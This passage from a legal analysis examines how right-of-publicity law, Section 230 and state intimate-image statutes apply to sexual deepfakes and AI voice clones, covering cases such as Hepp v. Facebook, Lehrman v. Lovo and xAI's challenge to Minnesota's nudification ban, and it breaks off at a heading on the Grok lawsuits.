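In *Young v. NeoCortext*, a federal court in Los Angeles applied the test to software that alters pictures of real people. NeoCortext's app, Reface, let users put their own faces on the bodies of celebrities in photographs and video clips. The free version added a watermark, which users could remove by paying for a subscription. Kyland Young, a former contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued under section 3344 in 2023 on behalf of himself and others in the app's library, alleging that NeoCortext was using their images to sell subscriptions.

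The company argued that copyright law overrode the claim because Young was complaining about the display of pictures that other people owned. Judge Wesley Hsu disagreed in September 2023, reasoning that Young was objecting to the use of his identity to promote a product, which copyright does not cover. NeoCortext also argued that swapping in the user's face transformed the image. Hsu was not persuaded that this settled the matter, since the rest of the picture still showed Young's body in the setting where he had become known. He refused to dismiss the suit but did not decide whether NeoCortext was liable.

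Reface removed the celebrity's face and kept his body, whereas a sexual deepfake often keeps a woman's face and puts it on another body. She is therefore easier to recognise than Young was in the finished pictures. But she could not rely on Hsu's point about the familiar setting, because the deepfake puts her in a setting where nobody has seen her.

In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a case in federal court in Manhattan, the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage accused the software company Lovo of selling clones of their voices under invented names through its text-to-speech service. They alleged that people working for Lovo had hired them through the freelance website Fiverr without revealing what the recordings were for. In July 2025 Judge Paul Oetken allowed their claims under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law to proceed, interpreting the statute's protection of a person's voice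 to include digital clones. He also let their claims under the state's consumer protection law and for breach of contract proceed.

Lehrman and Sage's false endorsement claim failed, although Waits had won on his. Radio listeners knew Waits's voice and thought he was endorsing the chips. Lehrman and Sage were largely anonymous, and Lovo was selling their voices as a product rather than using them to suggest that a known person approved of something else. Their lack of fame did not matter under sections 50 and 51, and because Lovo charged for its service, they could easily allege that it had used their voices for advertising or trade.

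Oetken treated the training of the software separately from the speech it produced. He dismissed the copyright claim over training because the actors had not adequately explained in their complaint how Lovo's use of the recordings infringed their rights. The clones' speech did not infringe copyright in the recordings, since copyright law lets anyone imitate a recorded sound. He let a narrower copyright claim over the use of an original recording proceed. Because Lovo was offering customers recognisable voices, the publicity claims did not depend on how it had trained the software. A woman whose photographs helped to train an image generator would likewise do better to base a publicity claim on a generated picture that shows her face.

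The radio host David Greene, who used to present NPR's *Morning Edition*, has sued Google, alleging that the male voice in NotebookLM's podcast feature imitates his. Google denies this and says the voice is based on a professional actor it paid. The dispute resembles *Midler*, except that Ford's agency had told its singer to imitate Midler. Greene would have a stronger case if listeners believed they were hearing him, because the judge in *Waits* told the jury that being reminded of the singer was not enough.

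### Whether a new scene transforms a real face

Suppose an actress sues a man in California over a sexual deepfake, and he claims the image is transformative. The courts in *No Doubt*, *Keller* and *Hart* all stressed that the avatars were doing what the plaintiffs were known for. The actress has never appeared in such a scene, so he can argue that he put her in a new role, as Sega did with Kirby.

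He can also cite a footnote in *Hoffman*, the case about the altered photograph from *Tootsie*, which Bybee summarised in his opinion. The Ninth Circuit indicated there that it would have found the picture transformative if it had applied the test, citing the substituted body and Hoffman's own complaint that the result was a false portrayal. Many sexual deepfakes also put a real face on someone else's body, so on that reasoning, misrepresenting the actress more would strengthen the man's defence.

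Most of the cases still favour the actress. Mosk required expression of something other than the likeness, and a realistic deepfake usually offers little else, since with a stranger's face it would be an ordinary pornographic image. The Third Circuit gave weight to a new context only if it changed the meaning of the person's identity, as the golf collage did, and in *No Doubt*, putting people in situations they would have refused was not enough by itself. The *Hoffman* footnote is weak authority because the court decided the case on other grounds. An adult performer would have the strongest claim, since a deepfake shows her doing the work she is known for and may compete with her own films.

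These arguments do not establish a rule. Someone who put a politician into a crude sexual satire could argue that it was a comment on the politician's hypocrisy, and Mosk expressly protected vulgar expression. The Third Circuit's remark about the Pope suggests that a shocking contrast may sometimes be transformative even when the likeness is exact. Judges also disagree about whether to examine the likeness or the whole work, which would matter if the deepfake were a few seconds of a long video.

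Mosk's economic reasoning is harder to apply to deepfakes. An actress who has never sold sexual pictures of herself loses no sales of them to a deepfake, so it does not threaten her market the way Saderup's T-shirts threatened the Stooges'. The question about fame is harder still to apply to a student. A deepfake of her may interest her classmates because they know her, but its value does not come from fame. If a court read Mosk literally, it could conclude that she generally has no claim. He was writing about celebrities, though, and a sensible court would adapt his test to ask instead whether the image's appeal depends on her identity.

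The test also gives courts no obvious way to consider her humiliation or her lack of consent to a sexual depiction. Judges reviewing intimate-image laws can weigh those harms directly when deciding whether a state may restrict the speech.

If the man gave the image away, he would have one more argument. In a footnote, Mosk imagined a fan who makes tribute T-shirts of a recently dead rock musician without profiting from them. He thought such a fan might deserve more First Amendment protection than Saderup, but left the question undecided because Saderup had sold his work.

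## Hepp v. Facebook and the liability of platforms

A woman who cannot find the maker of a sexual deepfake, or who mainly wants it taken down, may prefer to sue the website that shows it. But Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields websites from most such claims. Her best argument for an exception may be that her right of publicity is property.

### How Section 230 works

Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If a man uploads a deepfake to a website, he is the content provider, and the woman it depicts can sue him. Her state-law claims against the website, whatever she calls them, generally fail if they depend on treating it as the publisher.

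The statute also exempts several areas of law, including federal criminal law and "any law pertaining to intellectual property". A photographer can therefore still sue a website for copyright infringement. The statute does not define intellectual property. If the right of publicity qualifies, the woman can pursue that claim against the website even though Section 230 blocks her claims for defamation and false light over the same picture.

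### The newscaster's photograph

Karen Hepp presented a morning television programme in Philadelphia. In 2018 colleagues told her that a photograph of her was circulating online. According to the Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Third Circuit Holds that Newscaster’s Right of Publicity Claim can Proceed*, a security camera had taken it without her knowledge as she smiled in a convenience store. A Facebook advertisement used the photograph to promote a dating app, and it appeared in a gallery on a pornographic website. Someone posted it on the image-sharing site Imgur, and a Reddit user linked to it, which prompted indecent comments. Hepp sued under Pennsylvania's right of publicity statute and common law, but the trial judge dismissed the case, holding that Section 230's intellectual property exception covered only federal law.

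In the Third Circuit's *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), two of three judges revived Hepp's statutory claim against Facebook. Judge Hardiman reasoned that Section 230's exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property" naturally includes state law. Facebook pointed out that the neighbouring exceptions mention state law only where it matches a federal law. Hardiman replied that those exceptions show Congress knew how to limit an exception when it wanted to. Facebook also cited the statute's stated aim of an online market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Hardiman answered that markets depend on property rights, and that people would have less reason to build a valuable reputation if others could exploit it online without paying.

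He still had to decide whether the right of publicity was intellectual property, so he surveyed dictionary definitions of the term. *Black's Law Dictionary* listed "publicity rights", and several others listed trademarks, which he considered a close relative because they also protect commercial goodwill. He also quoted Justice White's remark in *Zacchini* that the right has little to do with feelings or reputation. This helps a woman who sues a website over a deepfake, because it supports her argument that the right is property, but it weakens her case against the deepfake's maker.

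Hardiman stressed that the ruling was narrow. He saw no threat to free speech because Hepp complained about an advertisement that might make people think she endorsed a dating service. Pennsylvania's statute protects only people whose likeness has commercial value that they developed through "time, effort, and money". Hardiman gave no opinion on other states' laws or on Hepp's common-law claim.

The court also did not decide whether Hepp had a claim over the pornographic gallery. The Czech company she had sued over it turned out not to have run the website, but the court gave her another chance to seek permission to add the owner as a defendant. The court had no jurisdiction over Reddit and Imgur because their business in Pennsylvania had no connection with the misuse of her photograph, so they left the case.

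### Perfect 10 and the dissent in Hepp

The trial judge in *Hepp* had followed the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill LLC* (Smith 2007). Perfect 10, which published an adult magazine and ran a subscription website, had sued two companies, CCBill and CWIE, for providing services to websites that posted images stolen from it. The trial judge in that case had treated the right of publicity as intellectual property, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's summary, *Perfect 10, Inc. v. CCBill LLC*. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling and read "intellectual property" to mean "federal intellectual property". Judge Kozinski, who had attacked the breadth of the right of publicity in *White v. Samsung*, was on the panel.

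Smith reasoned that state intellectual property laws differ in their names, remedies and aims, and that people can view a website in many states at once. If every state could define intellectual property for itself, a website could not know whether Section 230 protected it until a court had decided. He thought this would defeat the purpose of the statute.

Judge Cowen adopted this reasoning when he dissented in *Hepp*. Section 230 protects websites even from state criminal law, so he doubted that Congress had meant to expose them to every state's publicity law. He pointed out that those laws differ widely, for example on whether a plaintiff must be famous. He also noted that copyright law's notice-and-takedown system lets websites host users' material with some confidence. He feared that without similar protection from publicity claims, they would remove lawful speech to be safe. He also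 observed that the right of publicity grew out of privacy law, and that Hepp had called the sexual use of her picture "abhorrent and disgusting".

Hardiman has the better argument about the wording, since Congress wrote "Federal" in the exception for criminal law and left it out of the one for intellectual property. But Cowen's practical concern is also sound, because even after Hepp won on that point, neither she nor Facebook knew whether her common-law claim could proceed. Congress could settle the disagreement, as the NO FAKES bill would for digital replicas.

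### A false sexual profile

The disagreement matters most to people whose real complaint is humiliation. In June 2005 someone created a profile on AdultFriendFinder, a site for finding sexual partners. It described a recently separated 40-year-old woman in the Dartmouth College area of New Hampshire, listed her supposed sexual tastes, and included a nude photograph. A woman who sued as Jane Doe alleged that she had not created the profile and that the photograph was not of her. But the biographical details were so close to hers that people she knew believed the profile was hers. She learned of the profile more than a year after it was created.

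The company removed the profile when she complained, but she alleged that slightly altered versions stayed on its other websites for months and that it used extracts in advertisements aimed at people near her home. In *Doe v. Friendfinder Network, Inc* (2008), Judge Laplante of the District of New Hampshire held that Section 230 barred her claims for defamation, emotional distress, false light and disclosure of private facts, because an unknown user had supplied the information. The company did not become a co-author by offering a menu of sexual responses or making small edits, and it would have kept its protection even if it had known that the profile was false.

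Laplante let Doe's right of publicity claim proceed. He rejected *Perfect 10*, largely for the reasons Hardiman later gave about the statute's wording, and he doubted that state laws differed enough to burden websites. Cowen's examples make that doubt less convincing for the right of publicity. Laplante also held that Doe did not have to be famous, or to show at that stage that her identity had lost commercial value. Her allegation that the company had used her identity to attract customers was enough.

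Laplante distinguished the right of publicity claim from her other privacy claims because the others protected a personal right that nobody can transfer. But New Hampshire takes its right of publicity from section 652C of the Restatement, which describes appropriation as an invasion of privacy, so another judge could treat the same tort as privacy rather than property. Laplante's ruling is also only one trial judge's view. Cowen noted that in 2016 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court above Laplante, said in another case that applying the exception to the unauthorised use of pictures was "not free from doubt".

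If Laplante had followed *Perfect 10*, Doe would have lost all her state claims. He also let her proceed under the federal Lanham Act because the company's advertisements allegedly gave the false impression that she used its service. A woman in a deepfake could not make that argument against a website that never implied she was connected with it.

### The same image in Pennsylvania and California

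Suppose a user makes a sexual deepfake of a well-known Philadelphia newscaster and uploads it to an adult website, which uses it to advertise subscriptions. She sues the website's owner in a federal court in Pennsylvania under the state's right of publicity statute. Under *Hepp*, which the judge must follow, Section 230 does not block her claim because her likeness has commercial value and the website used it in an advertisement. She can then try to prove that the owner violated her right.

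If she files the same claim in a federal court in California, the judge must follow the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Perfect 10* and would probably dismiss it. Relying on Pennsylvania's publicity statute would not help her there, because the meaning of Section 230 is a question of federal law.

She may not be able to sue in Pennsylvania, however. Like Hepp, she would have to show that the website's business there was connected to the misuse of her image. An advertisement aimed at viewers in Philadelphia might be enough. Otherwise she might have to sue where the company is based, which for many large platforms is California.

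A nurse in the same position would have a weaker case in Pennsylvania, because her likeness probably has no commercial value under the statute. She would have to rely on the common-law claim that *Hepp* left open. If the website displayed the deepfake without using it in an advertisement, even the newscaster could not use Hardiman's answer to the free speech objection.

Courts also split in two recent suits over Facebook advertisements. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, scammers used the plaintiffs' likenesses to promote investments. The plaintiffs sued under section 3344, California common law and Florida's right of publicity, among other laws (Northern District of California, 2026). Judge Seeborg dismissed the suit in March 2026, holding that Section 230 barred any claim that sought to make Meta pay for harm caused by the advertisements' content. But a federal court in Delaware, which is in the Third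 Circuit, let the politician Mike Huckabee pursue an Arkansas publicity claim over advertisements for CBD, a cannabis extract. In *Mike Huckabee's False-Advertising-Related Case Against Meta Can Go Forward*, the law professor Eugene Volokh thought Third Circuit precedent was probably why the court considered the claim at all.

### When the service's own AI model makes the image

If the company's own AI model generated the deepfake, the company may itself be a content provider. Section 230 would not protect it in that case, so the woman would not need the intellectual property exception. She could also sue for false light and emotional distress, in either California or Pennsylvania.

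The main argument for this view is that the model produces something that did not exist before. According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that the statute does not protect a chatbot's output. Companies may reply that a model only remixes material that other people supplied. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defence should fail if the false information did not exist in any form until the chatbot published it. This reasoning fits sexual deepfakes well because the sexual scene is new, even if photographs of the woman already existed.

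A company's stronger argument is that the user chose the woman and asked for the picture. In *Friendfinder*, the user remained the only author even though the website supplied a menu of sexual responses. The legal scholar Jess Miers told Reason magazine that holding a company liable is hard to justify when it has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them.

But Section 230 defines a content provider as someone responsible "in whole or in part" for content, so the user and the company can both be providers, and the user's request is not a complete defence for the company. The website in *Friendfinder* let the user choose the false answers, whereas an image model creates the body and the scene that make the picture harmful. Miers's point is a better argument for changing the law, or for finding that a careful company did nothing wrong, than for treating the user as the only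 author.

Judges in California have begun to consider the question in suits over advertising tools. The Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest sued Meta over fake cryptocurrency advertisements that used his likeness. In June 2024 Judge Pitts refused to dismiss the case because the parties disagreed about whether Meta's tools were neutral or had contributed to the advertisements' content, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Must Face Australian Billionaire Forrest’s U.S. Lawsuit* (2024). Pitts also let Forrest argue that Meta itself had misappropriated his likeness, because he alleged that it earned more from advertisements that showed him.

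Seeborg went further in *Bouck v. Meta*, which he decided on the same day as *Suddeth*. Investors who had lost money in a share scam alleged that Meta's AI tool had turned the scammers' messages into new text and images. Seeborg accepted that the scammers had inspired the wording but held that it was "still the creation of Meta", so Section 230 did not protect the company. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) notes that the *Suddeth* plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements, which Seeborg treated as neutral help. By the same reasoning, a website that recommends a deepfake uploaded by a user would keep its protection, while a company whose model generated the image could lose it.

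*Bouck* is limited authority, however. Seeborg assumed that the investors' allegations were true and made no findings of fact, as the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out. He dismissed the case in June 2026 because, if Meta had helped to write the false statements, the investors were really alleging securities fraud, and a federal statute bars state-law suits of that kind. A woman suing over a deepfake would not face that problem, but even if she got past Section 230, she would still have to prove her claim. Under section 3344, for example, she would have to show that the company had knowingly used her likeness on a product or in advertising.

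Appeals courts may take time to settle the question. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, in an opinion by Judge Nguyen (2026), that Meta could not immediately appeal rulings that denied it Section 230 protection. A company that loses the Section 230 argument early may therefore have to defend the rest of the case before it can appeal. One suit that could test the question concerns sexual images of minors that xAI's chatbot Grok allegedly generated (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*).

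## New York's 2020 law and other state statutes on sexual deepfakes

A woman who sues over a sexual deepfake under the right of publicity must rely on rules that judges and legislators made mostly for advertisements and merchandise. Many states also have intimate-image laws, which forbid sharing sexual images of people without their consent, whether or not anyone profits. Some of these laws cover fabricated images. New York passed such a law in 2020 in the same bill as a new right of publicity, but legislators kept the two separate.

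### Two rights in one bill

The governor signed the New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2020) on November 30. It added section 50-f, a right of publicity for people who have died, and section 52-c, a right to sue over sexually explicit digital depictions.

Section 50-f makes a dead person's identity a form of property for 40 years, and the heirs, or whoever else acquired the rights, can sue. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), the section forbids unauthorised commercial uses of the likenesses of "deceased personalities". For "deceased performers", meaning actors, singers, dancers and musicians, it also forbids some digital replicas realistic enough to pass for a real performance. The statute applies only to people who were domiciled in New York when they died (Counsel Stack, *§ 50-f. Right of publicity*). The law professor Tyler Ochoa notes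 in *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect* that they must also have died on or after May 29, 2021, when the statute took effect.

Section 52-c lets the person depicted sue. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Private right of action for unlawful dissemination or publication*, requires that she appear, through "digitization", to give a performance she never gave, or that someone altered a performance she did give. Digitization includes realistically presenting another person's nude body parts, or computer-generated ones, as hers, and showing her in sexual conduct that never took place.

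She must prove that the defendant disclosed or published the material and knew, or should have known, that she had not consented. She does not need to be famous or to show that he used the material for advertising or trade. Section 52-c could therefore cover a man who sends a fabricated sexual video of a colleague around the office for free, whom section 51 probably does not cover. But section 52-c defines sexually explicit material as part of an "audio visual work", so a defendant might argue that it does not cover a single still picture. It also does not cover a man who makes a deepfake and shows it to nobody.

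Section 52-c requires more for consent than the written permission that is enough under section 50. The person depicted must sign a plain-language agreement that describes the material. They can withdraw consent within three business days, unless they had at least 72 hours to review the terms or their representative approved them. These rules would matter most to actors who agree to digitally created or altered nude scenes.

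The two sections originally treated disclaimers in opposite ways. Under section 50-f, a filmmaker could avoid liability for a dead actor's replica by putting a "conspicuous disclaimer" in the credits (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021), because the heirs had to show that viewers would think the use was authorised. Under section 52-c, a disclaimer is no defence. The difference makes sense because a notice can correct the impression that an estate approved a film, but it does not make a sexual picture of a real woman much less humiliating. Section 52-c therefore settles a question that Judge Boochever left open in *Waits*, whether people must believe they are seeing or hearing the real person.

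New York has since changed the rule for dead performers. The Right of Publicity Roadmap notes several amendments to section 50-f, including one that removed the requirement that a replica be likely to deceive the public. A disclaimer protected the filmmaker by preventing that deception, so it presumably no longer works.

Sections 50-f and 52-c both allow compensatory and punitive damages. Section 50-f also allows recovery of the defendant's profits and sets a statutory minimum, which suits an estate that has lost a licensing fee. Section 52-c instead lets a court order the defendant to stop and to pay the woman's legal fees. It sets no minimum award, so a woman who could not prove much distress or financial loss might recover little. She can sue within three years of publication or one year of discovering the material, whichever is later. A claim under section 51 generally expires after one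 year.

Section 52-c exempts material of legitimate public concern or of political or newsworthy value, but material does not count as newsworthy merely because the person in it is a public figure. That would rule out the simplest version of the argument *Penthouse* used to defend printing photographs of Pamela Anderson Lee and Tommy Lee. A publisher could still defend a deepfake as political commentary, and a judge would then have to decide whether the image itself contributed anything, much as Judge Wilson did in *Toffoloni*.

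The closing clauses of section 52-c, reproduced in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Civil Rights Law*, leave Section 230 unchanged, so a woman who sues a website over a user's upload must still overcome that federal protection. They also preserve her other remedies, so she could sue under section 51 too if the website used her picture in an advertisement. Section 50-f expressly creates a property right, which would help a plaintiff use Section 230's exception for intellectual property, but nobody can bring a claim under it for a living person.

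### Why New York did not simply widen section 51

An earlier, broader version of the bill, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, would have renumbered section 50 and added definitions that also applied to section 51, including one for digital replicas of living people. The final bill dropped these changes and left the right of publicity for living people unchanged.

The bill's text contains no reason for the change. Film companies opposed a similar proposal in 2018, and Disney argued that it would interfere with telling stories about real people. That objection has some force, because Section 51 covers only advertising and trade, and courts have protected news and fiction partly by reading those words narrowly. If the legislature had removed the limit for every kind of picture, the subject of an unauthorised biography could have sued its publisher. Section 50 also makes the same uses a misdemeanor,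 so changing both sections together would have broadened the crime.

A separate section avoided these problems by letting the legislature drop the commercial requirement for a small class of images, reject disclaimers, and add exceptions suited to sexual material, without affecting ordinary films or news photographs. It also avoided a difficulty with treating the right of publicity as property. Since *Haelan*, one attraction of the right has been that people can transfer it, but an actress who had sold all her publicity rights to a studio might find that only the studio could decide whether to sue over a deepfake. A claim under section 52-c belongs to her, and anyone who wants her consent has to obtain it for the particular material.

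### California and Tennessee

California had already adopted a similar arrangement. Section 3344 of the Civil Code protects identity against commercial use, while section 1708.86, passed in 2019, gives people a claim over sexually explicit digital depictions of them. Like New York's law, section 1708.86 does not require commercial use or accept a disclaimer as a defence. A person who creates and shares a deepfake is liable if they should have known that the person depicted had not consented, but a person who shares someone else's deepfake is liable only if they actually knew.

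The remedies in section 1708.86 suit a private person better than those in section 3344. A plaintiff can recover what the defendant earned, plus either her own losses, including emotional distress, or statutory damages. Those damages originally ranged from $1,500 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the defendant acted with malice. AB 621, which the governor signed in October 2025, raised the maximums to $50,000 and $250,000. Section 3344 sets a minimum of $750, and a plaintiff who loses under it has to pay the defendant's legal fees.

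AB 621 also extended liability beyond the person who shares the image, but only to people who knowingly help others break the law. A company that keeps providing essential services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of the violations may have to prove that it did not know what it was supporting. Public prosecutors can also seek civil penalties, which helps victims who cannot afford a lawsuit.

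Tennessee expanded its right of publicity instead. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act took effect in July 2024, after musicians and record companies campaigned against AI voice clones. Tennessee already treated a person's name, photograph and likeness as property, and the act added the voice, including simulations of it. This put the rule from *Midler* into statute, but without the requirement that the voice be widely known.

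The act made two further changes that matter for sexual deepfakes. Someone who makes another person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it, can now be liable even without an advertisement or a product. This rule could cover someone who posts a deepfake for free, although the act mentions neither nudity nor sex. The act also covers anyone who distributes software or another tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation.

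An app that exists only to undress people in photographs would be an obvious target of that second rule, although its operator could argue that the app was not built to imitate any particular person. The maker of a general image generator would have a stronger defense, because most of what its users produce may have nothing to do with real people. The act also exempts uses that the First Amendment protects, such as news and satire, but gives judges little guidance on sexual images. Because Tennessee's right is transferable property, it also raises the problem of the actress who has sold her rights.

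### Minnesota's ban on nudification services

Minnesota's law applies to the services that make the images, whatever their main purpose. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service must not let a user "nudify" a picture, or do so for the user. To nudify means to alter or generate an image of an identifiable person so that it shows an intimate part that was not in the original picture. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to the person shown. The law exempts services that require substantial technological or artistic skill from the user, such as ordinary photo editing software.

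The state does not have to prove that anyone shared the picture, that the service earned money from it, or that the owner knew about it. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can sue the service for an injunction, legal fees, punitive damages and up to three times her actual damages, including mental anguish. The law gives her no claim against the user who asked for the picture.

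MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes Minnesota's law as the first outright state ban on nudification technology, though Texas and California also have laws aimed at the operators of nudification services. Legislators approved the ban by 197 votes to 1, and it took effect on August 1, 2026. At a February hearing, three women had told legislators that a man they knew had made sexual images of them and dozens of other women. One testified that he had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account. Another said she had missed two months of work and gone into debt.

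Elon Musk's company xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool generates and edits pictures, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment because it covers too much lawful speech. At a hearing on August 19, xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, objected that the law makes no exception for consent, art or parody and would punish the company even for letting users nudify themselves, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. He suggested that Minnesota could focus on consent and distribution, and protect companies that act in good faith. xAI says it already bans such images and has sued users who evade its safeguards.

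In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office mainly replies that the law regulates a tool's function rather than anyone's speech. It points out that xAI itself calls Grok's output "images and videos that users create", and it argues that users' speech rights do not give the company a right of its own. It adds that xAI cannot represent users who want to make nudified pictures while banning and suing them.

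This argument could hurt victims in other cases. If Grok is only a tool for its users' speech, xAI has a better argument that Section 230 protects it, and Minnesota's law expressly leaves Section 230 unchanged. But the more xAI claims Grok's pictures as its own speech, the harder it is for xAI to argue under Section 230 that they came entirely from someone else.

The two sides also disagree about how strictly a court should review the law. A law that restricts speech because of its content generally has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral laws and requires the state to show that the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The state says intermediate scrutiny applies here because the law bans a technical feature. That is doubtful,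 since nobody can tell whether a picture breaks the law without looking at what it shows.

The state argues that the ban would survive even strict scrutiny. It says laws against sharing pictures take effect too late, because the injury begins when the service produces the picture, and because someone must first find the picture and identify its maker. It notes that xAI reported more than 70,000 cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026, although laws against such material were already in force. Those reports support the need for some further law, but they do not show that the law must cover consenting adults. The state replies that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one.

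Parody is harder for the state to deal with. The state argues that the law's realism requirement exempts parody because nobody mistakes a parody for a statement of fact. But a satirist can put a realistic body in an obviously absurd scene, and the law's test is only whether people would believe that the body part belongs to the person. xAI gives the example of a male politician turned into a shirtless strongman. The state answers that a satirist could make the same picture with ordinary editing software, but people without that skill would be unable to make it.

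The federal government supported xAI's criticisms in a statement of interest on August 18, but took no position on whether the court should block the law. The Justice Department said that federal law requires knowledge and that an adult did not consent, and exempts matters of public concern, while Minnesota's law has none of these limits. It said Minnesota might forbid an AI picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, for example, because the state's definition of an intimate part includes the breast and inner thigh. It also warned that strict state rules could hold back the AI industry, and cited the president's executive orders calling for a single national standard.

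### The injunction and the appeal

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's law on September 4 because xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued. The company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and Frank wrote that it would have acted sooner if it had genuinely feared such harm. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

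He also found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the images. By then the company had already changed Grok's image tools in Minnesota, according to Ticong's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (2026).

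Frank's reliance on delay had recent support. In February the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, had let the state keep enforcing a separate law against deepfakes meant to influence elections. The state legislator who challenged that law had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). But xAI's delay was much shorter, and the company had sued before the nudification ban took effect.

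xAI appealed, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold until it decides the appeal, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which cites CBS Minnesota. The judges may have thought that xAI was likely to win on free speech, or they may have disagreed with Frank only about the delay. Because xAI sued only the attorney general, it is also uncertain whether the order stops a person in a nudified picture from bringing her own suit.

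### Whether rulings on real images apply to fabricated ones

The highest courts of Illinois and Minnesota had already upheld intimate-image laws, in cases about real images that their subjects had expected to stay private. The defendant in *People v. Austin* (2019), Bethany Austin, found nude pictures that a neighbour had sent to her fiancé. The engagement ended, and he told relatives that she was to blame. Austin gave her side in a letter and attached four of the pictures. Prosecutors charged her under an Illinois law against disseminating private sexual images.

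The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law five to two. It applied intermediate scrutiny, partly because it thought the law depended on how the defendant had obtained the picture and whether the person in it had consented, rather than on what the picture showed. The law applied only if a reasonable person would have known that the picture was meant to stay private. The dissenting judges thought the law plainly regulated content, since it covered only sexual images, and criticised it for not requiring intent to harm.

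A year later, the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a similar law in *State v. Casillas* (2020). Michael Casillas had used a former girlfriend's passwords to obtain a sexual video of her and threatened to release it. She later learned that someone had sent it to 44 people and posted it online. The court held that the law would survive even strict scrutiny. It relied on the severe harm such images cause and on the law's limits, including the requirement to prove that the defendant intentionally shared the image without consent and the exceptions for matters such as lawful news reporting.

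Minnesota's brief overstates *Casillas* when it cites the decision for the claim that nonconsensual sexual images are "constitutionally unprotected". The court applied strict scrutiny, which would have been unnecessary if the First Amendment protected none of the images covered by the law at issue. The decision still helps the state, because it held that preventing this kind of harm can justify a carefully limited restriction on speech.

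The reasoning about harm applies well to deepfakes, since a woman whose employer or neighbours see a convincing fake may suffer much the same humiliation and loss of work as a woman in a real picture. The reasoning about privacy applies less well, because a man who makes a deepfake from a photograph on a company website has not broken a confidence or revealed anything true about the woman's body. The Illinois court's explanation of why its law was content-neutral would not fit a law that covers such deepfakes.

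A state could instead defend its law as a restriction on harmful falsehoods. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but several Justices distinguished laws against lies that cause specific harm, such as fraud and defamation. A law against deepfakes passed off as real would fit that distinction. But New York and California also cover labelled deepfakes, which would not fit it easily. To defend that coverage, the states would need to persuade a court that people have an interest in not having their faces used in sexual scenes, even when no viewer is fooled.

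The closest precedents involve pictures of children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that only appeared to show minors, including wholly computer-generated ones. The Court did not review a separate ban on altering innocent pictures of real children, but observed that such pictures affect those children's interests. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit upheld the federal ban on altered pictures as applied to a man who had put a young relative's face on a sexual image of adults. It found that the ban satisfied strict scrutiny even though no child had taken part in the scene. Frank would have to follow that decision, but a court might not extend it to adults because it rested on the special interest in protecting minors.

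New York's and California's laws are easier to defend on these precedents than Minnesota's. Both cover publication, require some degree of knowledge, and exempt material of public concern, as the law in *Casillas* did. Minnesota's ban applies before anyone shares a picture, and it covers companies that did not know about the picture. Austin and Casillas were both accused of sharing images, so neither court had to decide whether a state could stop a company from producing an image for a single user.

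## The lawsuits over Grok's sexualized images

Months before Minnesota passed its ban, people whose photographs Grok had altered sued xAI under older laws. Two groups of plaintiffs in California included claims under section 3344, the state's publicity statute. Those claims require a court to decide whether a company uses a woman's likeness when its image generator undresses her in a photograph at a stranger's request. News coverage up to early December 2026 reports no ruling on that question.

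### What happened on X

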